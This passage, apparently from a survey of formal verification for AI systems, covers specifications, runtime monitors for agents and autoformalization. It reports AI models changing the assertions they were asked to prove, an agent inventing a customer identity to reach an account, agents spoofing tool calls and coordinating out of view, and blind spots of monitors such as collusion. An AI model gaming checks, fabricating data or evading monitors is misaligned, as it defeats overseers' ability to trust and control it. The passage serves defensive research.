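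Fuzzing has a particularly good record on large systems. Donaldson's group used it to find more than 50 bugs in compilers for graphics processors, with no false alarms. Recognising a wrong answer is harder than triggering one. In the payment function, once 9,000 has gone out, about one amount in 480,000 makes the sum wrap round. A fuzzer that tries thousands of inputs a second would hit one within minutes, but the program would not crash. Someone has to program the fuzzer to add up the released amounts separately, which means writing part of the specification. Sometimes comparing two runs is enough. Adding a request for zero to the list should not change what the bank pays out, so a difference reveals a bug even if nobody knows the right total.

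Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge combined fixed checks with learned components. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final in 2025 and barred people from intervening. The finalists used language models to suggest inputs that might trigger faults and to write patches, alongside conventional fuzzers and program analysers. Running the program then showed whether a suggested input caused a failure. By Ghanem's account, the systems found 54 of 63 planted faults and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and patched 11 of them.

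Here too, a fixed procedure checked what a learned model had proposed, but it did so by running the program. An input that crashes the program is conclusive evidence of a fault. A patch that passes its tests may still fail on some other input, and a search that finds no fault doesn't show that none exists, since nine of the planted faults were never found.

### Correct proofs of the wrong specification

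Proof removes that uncertainty only for the property in the specification, which may require much less than its author intended. For example, the payment function's specification requires that the released amounts total no more than the limit. A function that refuses every request meets this requirement, so a verifier would approve it with a correct proof even though the function is useless.

A specification can also be empty, meaning that no input satisfies its precondition, which describes the inputs it covers. For example, if the precondition requires a list with no requests and at least one request, every program meets the specification, including one that pays out everything. A solver can catch this mistake if the auditor has it look for an input that satisfies the precondition.

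Even careful work needs this kind of check. The main theorem about xv6 limits what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands, such as one that repeats "hello world". It does not require anything to appear, so a machine whose screen stayed blank forever would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out and note that running the system in an emulator is enough to show that it produces output.

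A model that controls the specification can change it. Xu and colleagues found that the models they tested often altered the program or the assertion they were supposed to prove. On the newer programs, this happened in 18% to 73% of outputs, depending on the model. Excluding these outputs reduced the measured success rates by about 20% on average.

In one example, the assertion required every element of an array to be 0. The model changed it to allow a 1 wherever the element's position, divided by 65,536 and rounded down, was greater than 250. Xu and colleagues describe this as cheating. The two assertions are equivalent here because the array had fewer than 100,000 elements and the exception applies only beyond position 16 million. But Frama-C would also have accepted a harmful change, as long as the new assertion was provable.

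Xu and colleagues detected the changes with another fixed check, which compares the structure of the returned program with the original and confirms that every original assertion is still there. An auditor can prevent such changes by keeping the specification in a file that the model cannot edit, but this doesn't fix a weak specification. These rates measure how often models tamper with assertions they are given, and may be of little help in estimating how often they misunderstand a request when they write the specification themselves.

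Mutation is a way to look for weaknesses. The auditor deliberately changes the program and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still passes, the specification does not constrain whatever the change affected. Several mutants of the payment function show how this works:

| Change to the program | Limit only | Limit, and refuse only what exceeds the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each request with the whole limit | Rejected | Rejected |
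| Refuse every request | Passes | Rejected |
| Refuse a request that exactly uses up the limit | Passes | Rejected |
| Handle the last request first | Passes | Passes |

The second and third mutants expose a gap in the original specification, and the extra requirement closes it. The fourth still passes, because neither version specifies which customers the bank should pay first if it cannot pay them all. The bank may not care about the order, or it may have promised to pay the oldest request first, and the verifier cannot determine which.

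Mutation is automatic once someone has chosen the kinds of change to try, so it can keep pace with models that write code. Donaldson also recommends testing specifications with fuzzers, and argues that reviewing specifications carefully matters more now that AI can write the proofs. An auditor could write a dozen lists of requests, each with the payments that should result, and check that the specification allows those payments and no others.

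All these methods start from what somebody has already written. If the bank also requires a manager's approval for large payments, and both the program and the specification leave this out, no mutant of the program will reveal the omission, because there is no approval check in the program to alter.

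## Checking an agent's actions against formal rules

An agent that pays invoices or edits files chooses its actions with a neural network, so an auditor has no short program to prove correct. However, the agent normally affects the world through tool calls, such as "pay invoice 212" or "delete this file". A monitor checks each call against a set of rules, ideally before the call runs. Because the monitor uses only the calls and the rules, not the model's weights, each check takes the same amount of computation even if the developer replaces the model with one a thousand times larger. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, lists a rule monitor's computation per action as constant, however long the agent's plan is.

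### The payment rule as a state machine

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for the order of events. In it, "no payment before approval" becomes:

(¬pay) W approve

Here ¬ means "not". W, or "weak until", requires the left side to hold at every step until the right side happens, or until the end if it never does. An agent's log is finite, so Dantas and colleagues interpret such formulas over finite sequences. For a log of n events, with one event at each step, the formula means:

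for every i from 1 to n, if event i is a payment, then some earlier event j < i is an approval

A monitor can test this without rereading the log, because it only has to remember which of three states it is in. It starts in "waiting". An approval moves it to "approved", a payment moves it to "violated", and any other event leaves it where it is. Once it has reached "approved" or "violated", it stays there. Two logs of five actions show the difference:

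| Step | Compliant log | State after the step | Violating log | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice | Waiting | Read invoice | Waiting |
| 2 | Request approval | Waiting | Request approval | Waiting |
| 3 | Approve | Approved | Pay | Violated |
| 4 | Pay | Approved | Approve | Violated |
| 5 | Send receipt | Approved | Send receipt | Violated |

Both logs contain the same five events, so a check that only counted approvals and payments would pass both. In the second log, the monitor detects the violation at step 3. If the monitor sits between the agent and the bank's payment system, it can block the payment.

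This rule is too weak for a real bank, because one approval allows every later payment. An engineer could reset the machine to "waiting" after each payment, but an approval for invoice 212 would still allow payment of invoice 340. The monitor can match approvals to payments by running one copy of the machine per invoice. Its memory use then grows with the number of open invoices, but not with the size of the model.

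A monitor can't enforce some rules by blocking an action. One example is "Every payment is eventually followed by a receipt." The agent could always send the receipt later, so the monitor can report a violation only when the run ends.

### Before, during and after a run

If an agent's workflow is a fixed graph of steps, an auditor can check every path through it before the agent runs. The checker pairs each step in the graph with each state of the rule's state machine and looks for a path that leads to "violated". If the workflow sends urgent invoices straight to payment, for example, the checker returns that path as a counterexample. A graph of 5,000 steps and a machine with three states give at most 15,000 pairs, which a computer can search almost instantly. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool of this kind that checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows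 it checked, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy about human approval.

Many agents have no such graph because they choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. Model checkers can also examine a plan that an agent has written out, but the systems in the review handled only 5 to 30 actions.

Checking during the run avoids this problem, since the monitor needs only the next action and its own state. Authorization policies work similarly. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, a policy permits or forbids someone to perform an action on a resource under stated conditions. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a matching "forbid" overrides every "permit". But Cedar does not track earlier events, and each decision depends only on the request and the data supplied with it. To enforce the payment rule, the bank's own software has to record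 the approval and attach it to the payment request. The auditor must then check that software as well as the policy.

After a run, an auditor can replay the whole log, provided nobody has altered it. This is too late to prevent harm, but it lets the auditor check the results as well as the actions. One task in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, requires the agent to clear a user's YouTube history without deleting other browsing history. A fixed program inspects the history afterwards, so the check works whichever clicks or commands the agent used. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) applies similar checks to coding agents. If its detectors confirm harm, the verdict stands even if the agent later repairs the damage, and missing evidence never counts as proof of safety. Each detector covers only the effects that someone specified for that task.

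### What three systems guarantee

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that are enforced while an agent runs. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. For example, one rule is triggered by any bank transfer and requires the user to confirm the payment if the recipient is outside the user's family. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the language model reconsider, though this last response again relies on a learned model's judgment.

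The rules have a precise meaning, but Wang and colleagues do not prove anything about the agent. The protection depends on the monitor seeing every relevant event and on the conditions, which are ordinary Python functions, being correct. For example, a condition that recognised destructive commands by looking for `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, would miss a script that deletes the same files through a Python library.

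The checks are fast. Evaluating the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for an agent that writes code, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for a household robot, whose runs averaged 9.82 seconds. At 2.83 milliseconds each, checking the 70,000 messages and files from the July incident would take just over three minutes.

With the rules switched on, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories. Without them, it had carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly with the rules on, from 58.62% to 54.26%.

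In Wang and colleagues' test of the code agent, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, or 79%. The researchers report that the rules caught more than 90% of unsafe programs, and the share rises to 91% if we leave out two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw it was told to write. People who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 of them harmless, so about one interruption in six was a false alarm. It took only 25 rules to cover the 750 test instructions. However, the researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show how well rules handle hazards that someone has already described.

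*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) checks workflows before they run and logs afterwards. It describes the workflow in Lean, partly because temporal logic cannot express properties that depend on data. Lean first checks the workflow's structure, for example that no step reads a variable that has not been written. It then checks that each step's precondition follows from the postconditions of earlier steps. If a payment step needs an amount and an approver, but the earlier steps guarantee only an amount, verification fails.

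The proof rests on an assumption about the language model:

if a step's precondition holds, the model can produce a result that satisfies the step's postcondition

An auditor would most like to know whether a workflow's outputs actually meet its postconditions, and a claim that they can is weaker than a claim that they always do. Wang and colleagues therefore check the postconditions on recorded runs. They use Lean for precise conditions, Python programs for some facts that Lean cannot decide, and a language model as judge for conditions stated only in words. A language model also writes the preconditions and postconditions from the workflow's instructions, so the formal proof relies on language models both to state the conditions and to judge some of them. Workflows that passed verification outperformed those that failed by an average of 14.80% on hard software problems and 9.07% on questions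 about AI papers. The checks therefore seem useful for finding badly designed workflows, but passing them does not make a workflow safe.

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, addresses a narrower question about skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. Each skill has a manifest that declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or sending data over a network. If D is the declared set and τ is the record of a session, capability containment means:

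capabilities(τ) ⊆ D

A static analyser establishes this for the scripts by calculating a set that includes every effect they could have and checking that D allows everything in the set. The language model cannot be analysed this way, so Metere assumes that it may request anything, and a gate rejects any call whose capability is not in D. A solver then looks for a short sequence of calls that gets around these protections. With ten declared capabilities, one symbol for anything undeclared and eight calls, there are 11⁸ sequences, or about 214 million, which Metere considers few enough to search exhaustively.

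This argument doesn't require trusting the model, which makes it attractive for an audit. But the runtime, the software that executes the agent's calls, must intercept every call before it reaches the machine. The guarantee is also coarse, because the definition covers which capabilities a skill used but not what it used them on. A skill allowed to send data over the network could send it to the wrong recipient and still satisfy containment. Metere demonstrates the methods on his own firm's software, with 53 unit tests and a sample skill, so they still need independent testing.

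### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from "very low" to "high" certainty. Seven claims received the lowest rating, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. One of the seven, that enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains, rests on two studies. None of the nine received the highest rating. Of six enforcement systems compared in the review, only AgentSpec had published its overhead in milliseconds.

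The review itself has weaknesses. One author selected the studies, and three of the authors later checked the selection and found eleven relevant papers missing from it. The ratings may also be too high, because every claim started at "high", whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low".

*ProbGuard* (2025), a system created by several of AgentSpec's developers, reduced household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, while the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. It groups situations into symbolic states and uses past runs to estimate how often the agent moves from one to another. Suppose a robot holding a full mug goes to a laptop in 20% of runs, and pours the drink on it in half of those. While the robot holds the mug, the chance of a ruined laptop is 10%, and the monitor can intervene if that exceeds a chosen threshold. Because the probabilities come from the agent's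 past behaviour, a new model could behave differently enough to require new data.

### Safe steps and unsafe tasks

Blocking a bad action does not give the agent a good one to take instead. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied what happens to whole tasks on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. A run succeeds if the final database matches the right answer. They tested two open models with three agent designs on 165 tasks, running each task three times in each setup, for 2,970 runs.

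The simplest design let the model act directly. The most closely supervised one added a planner and a verifier that had the company's policy and could reject each proposed action before it ran. The verifier was the same language model as the agent with different instructions, not a fixed check. After each run, a fixed script looked for three kinds of violation: changing an account before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without confirmation, and inventing data such as a customer number.

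| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, policy verifier | Completed safely, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that with GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, but the model completed only 0.6% of the tasks safely. The third design, whose verifier lacked the policy, did no better on these tasks. The highest rate of safe completion in any setting was 5.3%.

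In the original figures, adding a verifier never lowered the rate of safe completion, which was already between 0% and 2.6% without one. The figures therefore do not support Dantas and colleagues' summary of this finding, which is that enforcement reduces that rate. The "tax" in the study's title is the extra conversation and computing, as runs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

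Most of the violations on the shop tasks were invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. A verifier might well have allowed the search, because it was told to approve every search for a customer's identity, while the script that labelled violations included invented details. The interception rate and the safe completion rate therefore seem to be based on different violations. If so, an auditor who saw only the 94.1% would learn very little about whether the tasks were safe.

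Even with a consistent count, checking each step would not ensure that the whole task is safe. If a verifier lets through 6% of bad proposals and the agent makes ten bad proposals during a task, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. Actions that each obey the rules can also cause harm in combination. For example, an agent with permission to read customer records and send emails could email the records to a stranger.

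Sah and colleagues blame much of the problem on the agents' inability to recover after a rejection. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative. But the agents usually failed even when nothing was rejected. Among runs with a verifier and no technical errors, 18.7% of those with rejections succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those without. Both models are also small, and stronger ones may recover better.

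Dantas and colleagues had found no independent replication of these figures by the end of August 2026. They cite two other benchmarks with a similar pattern. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while respecting every safety constraint, even though no monitor was blocking its actions. On the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

Replications will also need reliable scoring. *Veritas* (2026) tested the success checks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, against known good and bad runs. The checks passed in full for only 89 of the 146 airline and banking tasks. On 33 others, the check accepted at least one run that was wrong but nearly right.

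Sah and colleagues suggest catching invented identifiers with a fixed check that would reject any tool call containing an identifier that had not appeared in an earlier tool result. The check would also have to accept details the customer had typed, since the first lookup can use only those. It is simple to program and would have stopped the search for "John Doe", but they have not tested it.

Another remedy is to help the agent produce an acceptable action from the start. Agent-C, which Dantas and colleagues describe, uses a solver as the model writes a tool call to rule out continuations that would break a temporal rule. On retail and airline tasks, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. This is the best evidence so far that rules can be enforced without reducing task completion, although it comes from one preprint and Agent-C corrects only one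 action at a time. Using Agent-C also requires control over how the model generates text, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

### What the monitor cannot see

A monitor's verdict depends only on the events it receives. If two situations produce the same events, they get the same verdict, even if one is harmless and the other is fraud.

Suppose an agent summarises an invoice, a manager approves it, and the agent pays. This satisfies a rule that requires approval before payment. But if the summary left out that the supplier's bank details had changed the day before, the manager may have approved a payment to a thief. The log includes the summary, but checking the order of events cannot show that it was misleading. The bank could require the account number to match the one on file, which would catch this deception but would not catch a summary that misled the manager about whether the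 goods had arrived.

A user's intent is just as hard to observe. Wang, Poskitt and Sun give the example of a user who tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a colleague may have the same name. A rule can check whether the recipient's account is on a list of family members' accounts, but the tool call does not record which Bob the user meant.

Other harms never reach the monitor. Some agents in the July incident spoofed their tool calls, so a monitor that read only the transcripts would have checked some commands that the machine never ran. A monitor placed where the machine executes commands would have checked the real ones, but it could have stopped the agents from coordinating through their improvised message board only if someone had written a rule that covered it.

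Rules for individual agents can also miss what several agents do together. If one agent approves invoices and another pays them, the payment agent's log may show no violations even when the two are colluding. A monitor could read both logs, but someone would have to specify which combinations of actions were suspicious. Of the seven systems whose coverage Dantas and colleagues compare, one partly addresses safety between agents and the rest don't address it.

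If a language model labels the events, as in Alamdari and colleagues' system, a rule can also refer to conditions such as "the customer agreed to the change", but a wrong label can then produce a wrong verdict.

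## Turning written rules and perceptions into logic with learned models

Banks write lending policies in ordinary language, and the facts of a case may arrive as an email or a photograph. In a neuro-symbolic system, a learned model translates these into logical statements that a solver can use. This lets an auditor use the solver to check far more questions. But the translation, called autoformalization when the source is ordinary language, can introduce errors that the solver cannot correct.

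### From a lending rule to a verdict

Suppose that under a bank's policy, applicants qualify for a loan if their monthly repayments are at most 40% of their monthly income. Above that limit they do not qualify, unless a guarantor covers the excess. A language model first chooses variables for this rule:

- `income` and `repayments`, both monthly amounts
- `guaranteed`, the amount that a guarantor has agreed to pay each month
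- `qualifies`, which is true or false

It then writes the rule as a formula, in which ⇔ means that both sides are true together or false together:

qualifies ⇔ (repayments ≤ 0.4 × income) or (guaranteed ≥ repayments − 0.4 × income)

Later, the bank's loan agent tells an applicant who earns 3,000 a month that she qualifies for a loan with repayments of 1,500, because her guarantor will pay 100. The language model translates this answer into three premises (`income` = 3,000, `repayments` = 1,500, `guaranteed` = 100) and a conclusion (`qualifies` is true). An SMT solver searches for values that fit the policy and the premises, once with the conclusion true and once with it false. It finds values only with the conclusion false, because the limit is 1,200 and the guarantor covers only 100 of the 300 above it, so the answer is invalid. If the solver had found values only with the conclusion true,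 the answer would have been valid. Finding values in both cases would mean that the policy and the premises don't determine whether she qualifies, and finding none in either case would mean that the premises contradict the policy.

Now suppose the language model had taken "unless a guarantor covers the excess" to mean "unless there is a guarantor". It would have created a true-or-false variable, `hasGuarantor`, and written a different formula:

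qualifies ⇔ (repayments ≤ 0.4 × income) or hasGuarantor

The applicant has a guarantor, so the solver now accepts the agent's answer as valid. It would also approve someone with an income of 100, repayments of 5,000 and a guarantor who had promised to pay 1. The solver's reasoning is correct, but the rule is wrong, and the solver will enforce it on every application.

If the solver is sound, the system can wrongly approve an answer only when the model has mistranslated the policy or the answer. Some mistranslations don't change the verdict, so the system may be right more often than its translations are. But without further information about the translation, an auditor cannot claim a stronger guarantee for the whole system than for the translation step.

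The reasoning step is still useful because it can catch errors that language models miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon system that compares a chatbot's answers with a written policy in this way. In one example, a park has seasonal prices, senior discounts and prepaid credits. A chatbot claimed that $35.40 was not enough for a senior to get in during the low season, and two Claude models acting as judges agreed. The solver found that a visitor who bought 15 credits could get in for $35.34.

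### How often the translation is right

Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a language for describing possible actions and goals to planning software. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations were semantically correct. They note that such translations are usually well formed, so a syntax check would pass many of the wrong ones.

Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, found a somewhat higher rate for requirements on computer hardware. Claude models wrote 98 formal readings of sentences from four specifications. All were well formed, and 44 (45%) matched the intended meaning. The mistakes concerned timing, conditions and what to do when two requirements conflict.

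Accuracy is much higher on cleaner text. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates requirements into temporal logic over finite sequences, which can express rules such as "no payment before approval". It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered datasets, but only after the paper excluded 48.43% of the benchmark data for ambiguities and inconsistencies. This filtering makes comparisons between translators fair, since an ambiguous sentence has no single right answer, but an auditor cannot skip the unclear parts of a bank's policy. On real driving law, the main obstacle was that the formula had no term for something in the text. The misread lending rule likewise has no variable for how much the guarantor will pay.

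### What Amazon's 99% counts

Bayless and colleagues report "soundness" above 99% for Automated Reasoning checks, which seems hard to reconcile with these rates. They do not mean soundness in the logical sense, because the system does approve some wrong answers. Their test set contained 349 correct answers to questions about policy documents and 173 answers that were wrong, incomplete or impossible to support from the document. The published counts add up to 1,566 decisions, or three per answer. In its strictest setting, the system approved 176 times, 13 of them wrongly:

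| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 − 13 wrong approvals / 1,566 decisions | 99.2% |
| Precision | 163 right approvals / 176 approvals | 92.6% |
| Recall | 163 right approvals / 1,047 decisions on correct answers | 15.6% |

A system that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100% on this test, and one that approved everything would have 67%. The system reaches 99.2% partly by refusing to approve five out of six correct answers. The PDDL benchmark scores the translations themselves, whereas in Amazon's test a wrong translation doesn't lower soundness if it leads to a refusal or happens to produce the right verdict.

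In a later version of the paper, published under the same title, An, Bayless and colleagues report 99.4% soundness, 14.9% recall and 10 wrong approvals out of 179. They explain that their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. An auditor who relies on a particular approval instead needs the precision, which is the share of approvals that are correct, and about one approval in 18 was wrong.

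Precision also depends on how often the chatbot is right. About two thirds of the answers in the test were correct. If the system approved correct answers and incorrect answers at the same rates as in the test, its precision would be over 99% for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, but about 48% for one that was right 10% of the time.

In the 2025 test, Bayless and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which a language model judged each answer directly and approved it only if three judgements agreed. This method gave 330 approvals, of which 26 were wrong (7.9%, compared with 7.4% for Amazon's system). It also approved almost twice as many correct answers as Amazon's system did. Amazon's system therefore scored higher on soundness mostly because it rarely approved answers.

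*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) shows even more clearly how little a 99% score may mean. In its test, a model judged 206 programs, half of which were correct. It accepted only 2 of the incorrect programs but rejected 56 of the correct ones. Amazon's formula would put its soundness at 99.0%, although it was wrong on more than a quarter of the programs. The study's hybrid system gave a verdict only when it could support it with a proof, and 92% of its verdicts were right, compared with 72% of the model's.

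A hybrid system gives auditors a record to inspect, which a model's opinion alone does not. For a valid answer, Amazon's system returns the translated premises, the conclusion and the policy rules that justify the verdict, so an outsider can repeat the reasoning with another solver.

This approach is much slower than a plain rule monitor. AgentSpec's rules took about 3 milliseconds, whereas each check here takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mainly because it calls a language model three times. At that speed, checking the 70,000 messages and files from the July incident one after another would take 4 to 12 days, though a company could run many checks in parallel.

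### When several translators agree

One way to catch mistranslations is to have several models translate the same text independently, then have a solver look for a case on which the formulas differ. If one translator wrote the correct lending rule and another wrote the version with `hasGuarantor`, the two formulas would give different results for the applicant with the guarantor who pays 100. Once both formulas use the same variables, comparing them requires no judgement. For rules about sequences, *NeuroSTAR* turns each candidate formula into a state machine and compares the machines. Suppose one machine lets a single approval cover all later payments and another requires a new approval for each payment. The log "approve, pay, pay" satisfies only the first rule, so it can be used to show a translator exactly where the two readings differ.

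Automated Reasoning checks applies this idea to the chatbot's answers. Requiring three translations to agree made approvals rarer but not much more reliable. In the 2025 test, it cut wrong approvals from 22 to 13 and right approvals from 332 to 163, so precision, the share of approvals that were right, fell slightly from 93.8% to 92.6%. In the later version, precision rose from 92.2% to 94.4%.

One likely reason is that the three translators work from a single translation of the policy. If that translation contains only `hasGuarantor`, they can all agree on whether the applicant has a guarantor and still omit the amount.

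Shashank measured agreement between separate translations of the requirements themselves. His Formal Context Protocol (FCP) distinguishes conformance from fidelity. A program or design conforms if it satisfies a formal reading of a requirement, which solvers can decide. The reading is faithful if it captures what the requirement's author intended. No procedure can decide that, but a disagreement between two readings can show that at least one is wrong.

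In the hardware study, two Claude models independently formalized each requirement. All 45 of their disagreements exposed a real error. When they agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice. Trusting one model's properties would have certified 23% of the requirements that a design violated. FCP certified none of them, because it also required agreement between readings and left ambiguous phrases unresolved.

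FCP did worse on one of ten programming tasks. A store wanted code for gift cards with a maximum balance of $500 and a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more. The code had to reject any load "that would take it over" the maximum, but the request did not specify whether the bonus counted. Under the literal reading, which Shashank treats as intended, the code must accept a load of $495.01 onto an empty card, but the bonus then takes the balance over the limit, so the request contradicts itself. Both formalizers counted the bonus, as did all three models that wrote the code, so the formalizers missed the contradiction. As a result, FCP certified three violations, and proofs covering every possible input confirmed that the code satisfied the shared misreading.

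Counting the bonus is sensible, and a store owner might well have preferred it, but nobody had asked the owner. All the models came from the Claude family, so we can't tell from the study whether another company's model would have chosen differently. The errors of the judges on Kohli's panel were strongly correlated across companies, which suggests that changing company may not help much.

Shashank's remedy is to have one more model use the reading of an ambiguous phrase that the others did not choose. If the choice affects a requirement, FCP withholds its certificate and refers the question to the author. This removed the three wrong certificates but also held back 12 of 87 correct ones. A later version of the rule, written after he had seen these results, held back only three. Both versions depend on a model flagging the phrase as ambiguous. In the gift-card task, a model had flagged the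 phrase in only one of the two requirements it affected.

### Translating there and back

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test a translation by reversing it. A language model turns a rule into logic, turns the logic back into English, and then turns that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent by looking for a case that satisfies one but not the other. If they differ, a model tries to identify the first step that went wrong, and the system repairs that step and reruns any later ones, for up to three rounds. In a test on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, every solver comparison took under a second.

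The misread lending rule would probably pass. Its English version would be "applicants qualify if their repayments are at most 40% of their income or if they have a guarantor", and translating that back into logic would give the same formula. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient. Their repair loop also stops as soon as the formulas agree, even if the shared reading is wrong.

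The test did carry some information. Rules that failed it had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original text as rules that passed. However, another language model measured this drift by comparing each original rule with its English reconstruction. The evidence would be stronger if lawyers had read the formulas. How well the repairs worked also depended on which model made the diagnosis. GPT-5.2 was unreliable at this, and replacing it with Claude Opus 4.6 for that step alone made the targeted repairs work better than the alternatives.

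### Asking the owner of the rule

Only the bank can settle what its policy was meant to require. A solver can make that easier by turning a formula into specific cases. From the misread lending rule, it could generate an applicant with an income of 100, repayments of 5,000 and a guarantor, whom the formula would accept. A loan officer would ask how much the guarantor was going to pay, which would expose the variable missing from the formula. Automated Reasoning checks generates test cases this way. It also uses fixed templates to translate each rule into English for reviewers, so that no language model can distort the rule again.

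Bayless and colleagues tried this kind of review on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy denies refunds to people who did not travel on a flight that operated, but another section lists exceptions, including one for passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation failed to connect the exceptions to the rule. The solver revealed the problem because the rule and the exception gave contradictory results for the same passenger. The misread lending rule would be harder to find this way because it contradicts nothing else in the policy.

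After several person-hours of review, wrong approvals on the airline's policy fell from 2 in 13 to 0 in 20, and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. This is encouraging, but the test contained only 18 answers that should not have passed. A system that wrongly approved 15% of such answers would have about a one in 20 chance of approving none of the 18. Reviewers had also used some of the test cases while revising the policy.

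Longer documents need much more work. Amazon's system turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each rule would need about 49 hours, and if 1% of the rules were wrong, the reviewer would have to find about 15 errors. A bank can then use the reviewed rules to check all its later answers, until it changes the policy.

A solver can also find contradictions in a request before anyone acts on it. In another of Shashank's tasks, a store wanted free shipping on orders of $50 or more and also wanted the total never to fall when a customer added an item. A cart worth $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, while a cart worth $50 costs $50, so no program can satisfy both rules. FCP found this pair of carts and left the store to decide which rule to relax.

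Answering such questions can become a burden. On the hardware designs, FCP accepted only 7 to 31 of 104 model-written readings without human review, depending on how strict it was. A later automated run on the gift-card task certified seven requirements and asked 24 questions. Shashank counted the decisions but did not measure how long people took to make them.

A language model may also notice ambiguities without these formal tools. Researchers deliberately made 60 short programming requests unclear, and Claude alone asked a question about 56 of them. FCP completed a review of 53 and asked a question backed by a solver's result on 34. The solver contributed a concrete case that showed why the answer mattered.

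### Mechanical tests of a formula

In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) check translations of mathematics into Lean by adding two kinds of fixed test to a language-model judge. In one, a program evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. For example, the gamma function satisfies Γ(z)Γ(1 − z) = π/sin(πz), and at z = 1/2 both sides equal π. If a translator had written 1 + z instead of 1 − z, the left side would be π/2 and the test would fail.

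The other test looks for empty statements, whose assumptions can never all be true. A program replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the original proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. Mei and Douglas added this test after a model judged one such statement faithful.

They compared the combined method with a single judgement by GPT-5.5 on three sets of labelled statements:

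| Dataset | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 alone | Wrong among accepted, combined | Correct statements flagged, GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate mathematics | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combined method also uses a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to translate each statement back into English, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the fixed tests alone. The improvement was largest on special functions, where numerical tests are easiest to apply and where Mei and Douglas built the test set themselves. Sampling can still miss errors that occur only at isolated points, as when a formula fails only if z is a whole number.

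The test for contradictory assumptions would work equally well on a bank's policy. Numerical tests need an independent program that already computes the right answer, which a bank usually lacks. Past decisions that a loan officer has confirmed could replace that program, as long as they include unusual cases like a guarantor who covers only part of the excess.

### Specifications that contain a network

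Perception creates a harder version of this problem. To verify that a self-driving car's network always brakes at a stop sign, an auditor has to define which images show one, and nobody can write that definition as inequalities on pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, put a neural network inside the specification to do this job. If f is the car's network and h is a network trained to recognise stop signs, the property becomes:

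for every image x, if h labels x a stop sign, then f(x) brakes

Here h is a learned predicate, a condition evaluated by a trained model. The verifier can treat f and h as one larger network and search for an image that h labels a stop sign but at which f does not brake. If it finds none, the property holds for every possible image. This makes the question expressible in logic but slows verification, because the verifier may have to split cases on the units of both networks.

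The proof covers only what h recognises. Suppose h recognises 9,800 out of 10,000 photographs of stop signs and misses 200 in which snow covers part of the sign. The car could drive past all 200 without violating the property. If f and h learned from similar photographs, f is also most likely to miss those signs, so the proof leaves out the cases that matter most. h may also label some pattern of random pixels a stop sign. A verifier that searches every possible image may well find such a pattern and report a violation that could never happen on a road.

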